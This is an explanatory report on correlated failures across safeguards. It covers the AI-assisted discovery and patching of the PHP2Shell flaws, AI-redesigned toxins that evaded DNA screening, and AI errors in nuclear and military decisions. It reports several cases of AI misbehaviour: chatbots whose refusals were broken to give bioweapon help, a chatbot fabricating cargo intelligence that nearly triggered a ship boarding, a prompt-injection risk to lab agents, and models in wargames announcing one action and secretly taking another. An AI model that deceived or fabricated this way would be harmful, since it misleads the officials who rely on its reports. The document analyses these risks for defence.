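An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP, which makes it one of the largest shared dependencies on the internet. On 19 November 2026, its developers released fixes for 18 flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* (2026) puts the total at 17. At least three of the critical flaws were connected with PHP2Shell, a pair of worse flaws that the developers had patched on 21 October.

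In 2024, an outside audit had found the first signs of the October problem. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, admits that work on a fix stalled for months at a time because its developers feared releasing a bad one and had too much else to do. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

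On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's tools. Within twelve days, one of its researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit a flaw in PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The developers needed ten weeks to change the core of PHP safely. They planned to release the patch on 22 October but brought it forward by a day because details had leaked. The PHP Foundation accused another company, Chainguard, of breaking the agreed silence, which let potential attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

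In its official notice of 21 October, the PHP team urged everyone to update immediately and warned that the other measures it listed would not make a server safe (*News Archive*, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive said his company recorded tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions (The Vanguard USA, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The internet-scanning company Censys estimated that more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched a month later (Cybernews, *PHP won't let admins catch a break*, 2026).

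Discovery took less than two weeks and repair took ten weeks. A month later, installation was less than half finished. AI made the biggest difference to discovery. It also helped test the repairs, but people still had to write them, and millions of server owners had to install them.

The November release adds to the evidence. One of the critical flaws, which the press called PHPAfterShell, gets round the October patch, so people who had updated promptly had to update again. TecAdmin's *PHP Security Advisory Nov 2026* (2026) explains that another was left over from an incomplete October fix. The developers had announced a third on 23 October but left it for the next regular release, because an attack would need an unlikely combination of settings. They told users which feature to switch off until then. That seems reasonable for a small team, but it left a critical flaw public and unpatched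 for nearly four weeks.

The official advance notice for November was less alarming than October's. It said the critical flaws could be exploited only with unusual settings or uncommon set-ups. TecAdmin, however, reports that some of them involve features that typical servers use. Infosecurity Magazine credits AI with discovering only one of the 18 flaws, PHPAfterShell, so the size of the batch alone is not evidence that AI is finding large numbers of flaws.

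### The damage from precautions

The British and European cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not patch immediately. Many did, and in Britain 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Sites run by London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services were also taken down, as were parts of Wikipedia, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its security guidance.

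This resembles the hospital example, in which a shared warning disconnects many healthy machines at once. But here people made the decisions, could choose which services to suspend and could restore them once they had installed the patch. The advice was probably sensible given what the agencies knew that day. But about three weeks later ITPro found only a handful of confirmed break-ins, so in the short run the precautions may have interrupted more public services than the attackers did.

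Later reports described more serious attacks. The security company Check Point found attackers using PHP2Shell against its own security gateways from 30 October, in some cases to install destructive tools. Other attackers broke into firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. Flaws in firewalls particularly increase the risk of a cascade, because organisations use firewalls to separate parts of their networks. If many firewalls contain the same flawed code, an attacker can get through barriers that looked independent.

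### The case for finding flaws first

The PHP flaws had existed for many years before anyone examined them with an AI model. Tom's Hardware briefly argues that they were harmless until AI made them exploitable. A researcher at Wiz, the security company that found both flaws itself, similarly said that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one".

But the flaws would have stayed harmless only while attackers lacked comparable AI. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and Wiz followed less than two weeks later. Attackers with similar models could probably have found it before long too, and they would not have told the PHP developers. The three discoveries are weaker evidence of this than they look, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with OpenAI's tools, and an audit had pointed to the area in 2024. Still, it seems much better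 for defenders to have found the flaw first.

Defenders also used the ten weeks well. OpenAI brought together the PHP developers, security companies and government agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). About nine hours before the public announcement, Cloudflare had rules in place to block the known attacks, including for customers on its free plan. Many websites therefore had some protection before their owners heard of the problem.

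PHPAfterShell is a good example of AI checking a human repair. Depthfirst, a security company, used models tuned for security work to find the gap left by the October patch. The developers closed it in November, a day after announcing the release time to users. When the fix was released, Root.cz had heard of no attacks using the new flaws. The second round went much better than the first, with the leaks avoided and the release time fixed in advance.

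The people involved are cautious about how much AI can do alone. A consultant quoted by ITPro noted that a human had decided where Calif's model should look, and the Calif researcher who found the flaw said that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". The PHP Foundation also had to deal with many AI-assisted reports, some of them wrong. It had set up a security team in May 2026 with a grant for open-source security (The PHP Foundation, 2026), and in October it asked the companies and governments that depend on PHP for steady funding. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, which should help defenders with small budgets but would also bring the company new customers.

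More money and better models would help to find and repair flaws, but getting the repairs installed is harder. PHP is built into many products whose owners may not know it is there. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes one forensics expert: "So many embedded installations out there that will never be patched." Attackers can use a published flaw against those devices for as long as they stay online, and each further discovery gives them another.

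## How could AI weaknesses affect several biosecurity safeguards at once?

Someone trying to obtain a dangerous toxin or virus would face several safeguards run by different organisations. A chatbot may refuse to help, a DNA supplier may reject the customer or the order, a laboratory may restrict access to its samples, and health agencies watch for unusual outbreaks. Together, these safeguards protect much less if they all tend to miss the same things.

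### Where AI is already in use

AI developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but the refusals sometimes fail. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make such weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. An attack on one model can work on others with a similar design, so several chatbots may fail in the same way.

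Specialised protein-design tools are harder to control because many are open source, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, so people can run their own copies without a supplier's filters. Checks at the design stage are still experimental. *PEN-STACK* (2026) proposes one for AI agents that help write genomes. It gave the expected result on eight test designs, but its rules were tested against those same eight, so its error rate on new designs is unknown. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents as a way to help DNA suppliers judge what they are shipping.

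Suppliers also check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. AI could gather the evidence for these checks. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the best model had an average pass rate of 89.8% on this task, compared with 79.7% for people. The comparison favoured the models because the researchers had refined the models' prompts against the scoring rules, which the human screeners never saw in full. The test did not take place in a DNA company, and the study recommends pilots as the next step.

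Synthesis screening software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. Most of this software uses similarity search rather than AI. AI tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does are still in development.

Laboratory controls include training, restricted access, protective equipment and records of dangerous samples. AI has begun to run laboratory experiments, though mostly in demonstrations. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures to find a cheaper way to make a protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

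Among biosecurity safeguards, disease surveillance has used AI the longest. For example, the World Health Organization's EIOS system uses machine learning to scan news and other public reports for signs of an outbreak, and analysts assess what it finds.

### Testing the screening tools with redesigned proteins

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. That makes synthesis a natural place for a safeguard, whatever tool produced the design.

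A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Chains with quite different amino acids can sometimes fold into nearly the same shape. Screening software that looks for resemblance to known sequences might therefore miss a dangerous protein whose sequence AI has rewritten.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI-redesigned toxins could evade the screening systems of two large DNA suppliers. Up to 100% of their redesigned versions of one toxin went undetected, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. That figure comes from a small pilot, not the main study.

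*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, described the larger test, and the final version appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers used open-source AI tools to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They sent the sequences to four developers of screening software, whose tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

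After the developers updated their software, the tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants that computer measures had judged more likely to work like the original protein. The 3% they missed is a share of those variants, not of all 76,000. *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the tools mostly did not flag variants that were unlikely to fold into a similar shape. This may be reasonable, since a protein that folds wrongly is probably harmless, but it means the result depends on how well the computer measures identify the dangerous designs.

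This is evidence that the tools share a weakness, though not equally. Wittmann and colleagues found that not every tool could reliably detect the variants before the update, which implies that some did much better than others. The tools seem to fail more independently on familiar sequences. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a blind test based on current screening recommendations. Every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern, and most disagreements involved a single tool differing from the rest. A supplier that had compared tools only on tests like this could have overestimated how much protection a second tool would add against redesigned proteins.

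The tools may also share some history. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research programme on AI-enabled threats, an earlier US intelligence research programme produced three screening tools. Different product names are therefore weak evidence that two tools will make different mistakes.

### A coordinated repair

The researchers kept the weakness secret while they worked on a fix, an approach borrowed from computer security, where specialists tell the makers of flawed software before they tell the public. Over ten months, a team from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, screening companies and research organisations developed updates and distributed them to DNA companies around the world. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes early arguments about whom they could safely tell. Even after publication, anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply to a non-profit organisation, the International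 Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

This went better than the PHP repair, where details leaked and millions of server owners had to install the patch. The field is much smaller, which probably helped. IFP, an American think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. A group that small can coordinate quickly but would struggle with several urgent repairs at once.

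An update also protects only the suppliers that install it. Screening is still voluntary for many suppliers, and some don't screen at all. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, so an American rule would leave much of the market uncovered. There seems to be no public count of how many suppliers have installed the 2025 updates.

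### Do the redesigned proteins work?

The researchers used software to predict each protein's shape and compared it with the original's, but they never made the proteins. A predicted shape can be wrong, and even a protein with the right overall shape can fail if a small part is slightly out of place. The protein may also be unstable or impossible to produce in useful amounts. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (Michigan Public, 2025) that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

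*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Redesigned versions with the right predicted structure did not necessarily keep their activity. The paper concluded that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection and still work. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money.

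This is the best available evidence that the original weakness was less dangerous than the headlines suggested, but it isn't conclusive. Harmless stand-ins may behave differently from toxins, and an unreliable design tool can still succeed occasionally. Finding those successes among the failures would take time and skill.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the updated software a harder test, using orders that contained only pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved. The researchers judged the updated tools effective against widely used design software.

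However, their test used designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. It was a fair way to find out whether breaking up an order defeats the software, but it provides little evidence about the designs that the tools had missed.

Wittmann and colleagues also expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Schneier, a computer security expert, doubts that detection will keep up at all. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for screening by function, which means checking what a sequence does rather than what it resembles. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that several tools already go beyond simple similarity and that each "claims to be 'AI-resilient'". But the 2026 study found that no tool able to predict function and consider the wider context of an order was ready for everyday use.

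### When a different tool helps

Using a variety of screening tools can strengthen or weaken screening, because a customer can choose the supplier. Suppose there are four tools, each of which misses 3% of dangerous orders. If one company runs all four and holds any order that at least one of them flags, a dangerous order gets through only when every tool misses it. If four companies run one tool each, a customer whom one company refuses might try the next, and the order gets through once any company's tool misses it.

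| | The tools' misses are independent | All four tools miss the same orders |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs all four tools | about 1 in 1.2 million dangerous orders gets through | 3% get through |
| Four companies run one tool each | about 11% get through somewhere | 3% get through |

Using different tools adds a check when one company runs them all on the same order, but when each company uses a different one, a customer refused by one company can try another. The 11% figure is based on the assumption that companies don't warn one another about refused orders. Such warnings would make repeated attempts much riskier for the customer. The arithmetic supports running several different tools on each order and sharing refusals, rather than giving every supplier the same software.

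The extra false alarms would add to an existing burden. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a sequence of concern.

Customer checks add separate protection, because redesigning a sequence doesn't make its buyer look legitimate. But staff can let the result of one check influence the other. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised genetic material related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main biosecurity group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), called the test misleading. It argued that the companies knew the orders were linked to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts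 Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly.

That may be a fair defence of the companies, since a respected laboratory often has good reasons to order unusual DNA. It also means someone who could pass as a member of such a laboratory might weaken two checks at once. If many suppliers used the same AI model to vet customers, a false record that got past the model at one company could get past it at the others.

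### The quiet failure of Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated US flu levels from people's Google searches. Official figures, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from reports of doctor visits, were a week or two behind. Flu Trends could produce an estimate almost immediately, and at first its estimates closely matched the CDC's figures.

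In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which came in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the CDC's figure.

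The website kept publishing plausible numbers, and only a comparison with the slower official data revealed the problem. Lazer and colleagues suggested two causes. One was that the original model partly detected winter rather than flu. Its developers had to remove searches that happened to rise in the same season, such as those about high school basketball, which Lazer and colleagues saw as a warning that the model was fitting coincidences. The other was that Google kept changing its search engine in ways that altered what people typed. Lazer and colleagues also found that three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than the model did. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

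Flu Trends did limited harm because the CDC had kept collecting reports from doctors. If health agencies had stopped collecting those reports to save money, nobody would have had a good way to find the error. Lazer and colleagues got their best results by combining the search data with the official figures.

Disease surveillance today mostly draws on several sources of data. The CDC tracks flu through doctor visits, laboratory tests, hospital admissions and wastewater, so a strange result in one source stands out against the others. It also combines forecasts from many research teams, but these are less independent than one might expect given how many teams contribute, because most teams fit their models to the same official data.

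Surveillance and synthesis screening can also miss the same pathogen. Many laboratory tests identify a pathogen by known features, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that design tools could produce variants that current diagnostics miss. Such a variant could escape synthesis screening for the same reason. Counts of hospital admissions provide some protection because they include patients with pneumonia whether or not a test can identify the cause. According to the same article, defenders could also use design tools to make proteins that capture a pathogen and make it easier to detect.

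### Corrupted lists, records and case counts

A safeguard can also fail if someone alters the data it depends on. Government lists of dangerous organisms are not organised by genetic sequence, so the IGSC has maintained a shared database for its members. In 2025 it set up a separate consortium to produce a list of sequences that every screening system should catch. A shared list helps smaller suppliers, who could not compile one themselves, but tampering with it could weaken screening at every supplier that relies on it.

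If an intruder deleted an entry from such a list, every tool that downloaded the new version might begin to pass an order it would have stopped the day before, and none would report an error. This would be a common-cause failure. If the intruder instead added thousands of harmless sequences, suppliers would notice the flood of false alarms, but some might switch off the check to keep their business running.

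The standard defences are fairly simple. The list's publisher can sign each version digitally, so that a supplier's software rejects a file that someone else has changed. A signature does not help if the intruder controls the publisher's system, as happened with the tax program that spread NotPetya. Suppliers can also run a fixed set of test orders after each update and hold back the new version if the software passes an order it used to flag.

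In a laboratory, an intruder might alter the inventory to hide a missing sample, or give an outsider's pass card access to a restricted room. Staff can check the inventory independently by physically counting the samples. AI agents add another risk if the laboratory lets one account control both the records and the equipment, because a single prompt injection could then alter both an experiment and the record of it.

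False outbreak data could delay a response or trigger an unnecessary one. An AI model that summarised the figures for officials would pass the error on, perhaps in more confident language than the original. Local doctors might notice that the cases on their wards did not match the national figures, but they would need a way to report the mismatch that didn't rely on the same database.

Intruders have tampered with medical information before. In late 2020, intruders stole documents about Covid-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency, and some appeared online. The agency said the intruders had altered some correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. However, they changed only the leaked copies, and the agency's own records remained available for comparison. There appears to be no public case of an intruder altering a DNA supplier's screening list. NotPetya disrupted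 vaccine production by stopping computers, not by falsifying data.

### From a missed order to an outbreak

Several scientists responded to the 2025 study by pointing out that an attacker would still face many obstacles. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, took the risk seriously but noted that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin "requires expertise, equipment, time and money". Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig made a similar point in heise's *Study* and warned that strict rules could delay legitimate vaccine work.

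The study also concerned individual proteins. A toxin can poison people, but it cannot copy itself or spread between people, so even a working toxin from a missed order would not start an epidemic. An epidemic would require a whole infectious organism, which is harder to make and involves many more chances to fail.

Attempts also seem to be rare. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. James Diggans, its head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". A company can refer only the orders it notices, so there may have been more attempts than referrals, but many clumsy attempts would probably have led to more referrals. The low number is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, or about what will happen if AI makes the work easier.

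Part of the objection rests on barriers that AI may lower. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to the Hindustan Times. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the scientists had the skills and equipment to make and test them. Still, the study is evidence that AI can design a complete, working virus, which the study of redesigned toxins had left open. Better chatbots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed to make and test one. Progress in AI would then weaken screening, refusals and the protection provided by scarce expertise together, although over years rather than minutes.

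This slowness is an advantage that network defenders rarely have. An order takes days to arrive, laboratory work can take months, and people can intervene at each stage. The screening companies could take ten months to repair the weakness because nobody was known to be using it. Having several chances to intervene supports the layered approach that RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses, in which no single safeguard has to catch everything.

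The advantage largely disappears once a contagious disease is spreading. Health agencies can still isolate patients, trace contacts and distribute treatments, but each new case can cause more, and several generations of infection may occur during a two-week delay. A surveillance error at that stage would do much more harm than a screening error that lasted just as long months earlier.

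## How could AI errors enter nuclear decisions and nuclear plants?

A missile launched from a silo in Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may need only ten or fifteen minutes. The people who judge a missile warning have only part of that time, and much of how they work is secret. The public learns about it from official statements, declassified studies of old accidents and, lately, leaks to journalists.

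### From sensor to decision

The American NC3 system is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within about a minute of launch. Ground radars can detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above the horizon. Officers at a warning centre use both kinds of data to judge whether the readings could come from an attack, and state how confident they are. If they take the warning seriously, they start a conference call that brings in senior commanders and finally the president, who alone can order a launch and may have less than ten minutes to decide. Staff confirm the president's identity with a code. An encrypted order then goes out to the crews, who compare it with codes in their safes before acting on it.

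Satellites and radars are an example of diversity. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects a solid object, so whatever fools one will probably not fool the other. American officers want both to agree before they treat a warning as real, although waiting for the radar takes minutes.

Intelligence reports reach the same people more slowly and affect how they interpret a sensor reading. An officer who has read for weeks that the other side is preparing for war will take an odd signal more seriously than one who has not. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to estimate how far the Soviet Union was falling behind the United States, and told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack. Some sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. None of this could have launched a missile, but it could have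 made a false alarm more convincing.

### How people caught three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, and at other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Somebody had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites. None had detected a missile, and within about six minutes NORAD concluded that the attack was not real.

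The next false alarm came on 3 June 1980, when a computer chip that cost less than a dollar failed in NORAD's equipment. The equipment constantly sent messages to other command posts to show that the line was working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. But the reported number of missiles kept changing in a way that made no sense for an attack, and NORAD's own screens showed no missiles.

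On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had been rushed into service and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

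Much of this story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Officers above him would also have had to make decisions, so the claim that a different report from Petrov would have led to war is a guess.

In 1979 and 1980, people stopped the error because they could check sources it had not affected. In 1979, the test data was in the warning computers, so the sensors were still reliable. In 1980, the faulty chip was in the line to the other command posts, and NORAD's own displays did not depend on it. Petrov had less to check, because radars cannot detect a missile until several minutes after its launch, and the lack of a radar detection means little before then. He relied mainly on his idea of what a real attack would look like.

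In the first two cases, the false data also had exactly the same form as real data, so no one could tell a test from an attack by looking at a screen. After the 1979 alarm, the US Air Force moved its testing to a separate site.

### What is known about AI in nuclear forces

No government has published a list of the AI tools in its nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help his staff handle information faster and give leaders more time, but that it should never make the decision. He was stating an intention and did not name any system in use.

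CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that the Pentagon had ordered the removal of Anthropic's AI from military operations within six months, and that an internal memo suggested the AI was used in areas including nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. The term "nuclear weapons" is broad enough to cover both a tool that schedules warhead maintenance and one that interprets radar data, but only the second could produce a false warning.

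The evidence is firmer for AI use in conventional war. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted intercepted signals and satellite data during the 2026 war with Iran to flag possible targets for commanders. Missile warning also relies on satellites, so similar tools could be useful there, but this doesn't show that anyone has installed them.

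Most of the uses that analysts discuss are ones where AI would advise or filter, and the errors would differ:

| Use | A possible error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | The model labels a reflection as a missile | A different kind of sensor |
| Intelligence | The model misreads a document or invents a fact | Somebody who reads the original |
| Planning | The model leaves out a cautious option or underrates its chances | Planners who have drawn up their own options |
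| Communications | The model routes an urgent message through a link that has failed | A second link that the model does not control |

The intelligence row is no longer hypothetical, if a report from September 2026 is right.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. An intelligence report had repeated a chatbot's claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

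The incident began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. Accounts differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot chose the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied both kinds of information. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the signals as coming from government holdings, which suggests that the chatbot may have retrieved them itself. If so, anyone checking the answer would first have had to find out what the chatbot had retrieved.

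At this stage the error was on one analyst's screen. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The error probably gained the most credibility at this step, because it now looked real, as the test data had in 1979. Most people know that chatbots make things up, but readers of a standard intelligence report expect that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence and stands behind the conclusion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it removed the main clue that the first answer needed checking.

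The mixture of sources may also have made the report more convincing. The chatbot had drawn a single conclusion from public records and intercepted signals together, but if the report cited both, a reader could easily have taken them for two separate confirmations, like a satellite and a radar that agree.

Each later step made the claim look better supported. A pilot already in the air, or a boarding team member with a weapon ready, will usually assume that somebody has checked the reason for the mission.

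Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called the operation off. Like the officers of 1979, they had gone back to the underlying data, but the published accounts do not explain who asked for the second look, or why. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the mission. The rules may have required a review before any boarding, in which case a safeguard worked, though late. It is also possible that the military was lucky and one officer happened to be curious.

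### How much weight can the ship story bear?

The account rests on four unnamed people. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, the Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii, the source of the intelligence on the manifest, did not respond to requests for comment. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN, so they are not independent confirmation. Some details also became more definite as outlets repeated the story. The Times of Israel wrote that the supposed components were going to Iran, whereas NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* noted that CNN had not specified the ship's destination.

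CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying either. One source called the report "entirely false", but outsiders cannot tell how bad the chatbot's mistake was. It may have invented the components, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry that a tired person could also have misread.

US senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

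The incident matters here because China has nuclear weapons, and because a nuclear crisis would probably begin with something like a clash at sea. It did not involve nuclear command, no sensor reported a missile, and nobody considered a nuclear launch.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. When inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, they found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. However, they were at peace and had weeks to negotiate. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have left much less time for that. The Yinhe case also shows that analysts could be badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before they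 had chatbots.

AI may have made such an error more likely by making it quicker and easier to commit. CNN's sources said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster and that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several of them thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That fits research on automation bias, but it is a few people's impression, not a measurement. The scale of use is better documented. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its AI service, within five months. With that many users, even a very low rate of serious errors would produce some, and officials told CNN that there was no single standard for catching them.

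Nobody has identified the chatbot. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a second analyst who checked the claim with a different government tool might have been using the same model.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The ship incident involved a factual error. AI could also give bad advice, and researchers have tried to study this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis.

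In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced their intended action, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne had assigned each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

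The most often repeated result is that 95% of the games (20 of 21) involved the use of nuclear weapons. A game counted towards this figure if either side reached an option numbered 450 or higher even once in 40 turns. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force.

Payne labels everything from 450 upwards "tactical use", meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets. But some options above 450 are threats. Option 850 is a threat of strategic strikes, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland, and 950 is a final warning. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Some of the 20 games may therefore have qualified without any weapon going off. The paper's second figure of 95%, which is easily confused with the first, is for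 games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

The figures for individual models are lower, because either player could make a game count. Each model played a side 14 times.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
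| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases, both with GPT-5.2, came from a rule Payne added to imitate accidents. When a player chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result.

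### Why the games are a poor forecast

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", though it is less surprising in a game where a concession loses territory and no lives are at stake.

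The instructions also encouraged escalation. In some scenarios, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. One of the two leaders was a man with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, and the models may simply have played the part well. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain everything. That is fair, but they may still help explain the high level of escalation the models had in common.

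The games also had no human comparison group, so they cannot show whether people given the same rules would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But even experts in an exercise know that nobody will be killed. Real leaders in a crisis have advisers who disagree with them, allies to talk to and families in the target area. Nuclear-armed states have had many crises since 1945 without using the weapons, although Payne notes that luck may partly explain this.

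Payne does not claim much statistical confidence from only 21 games, and he expected newer versions to replace the models soon. He also writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

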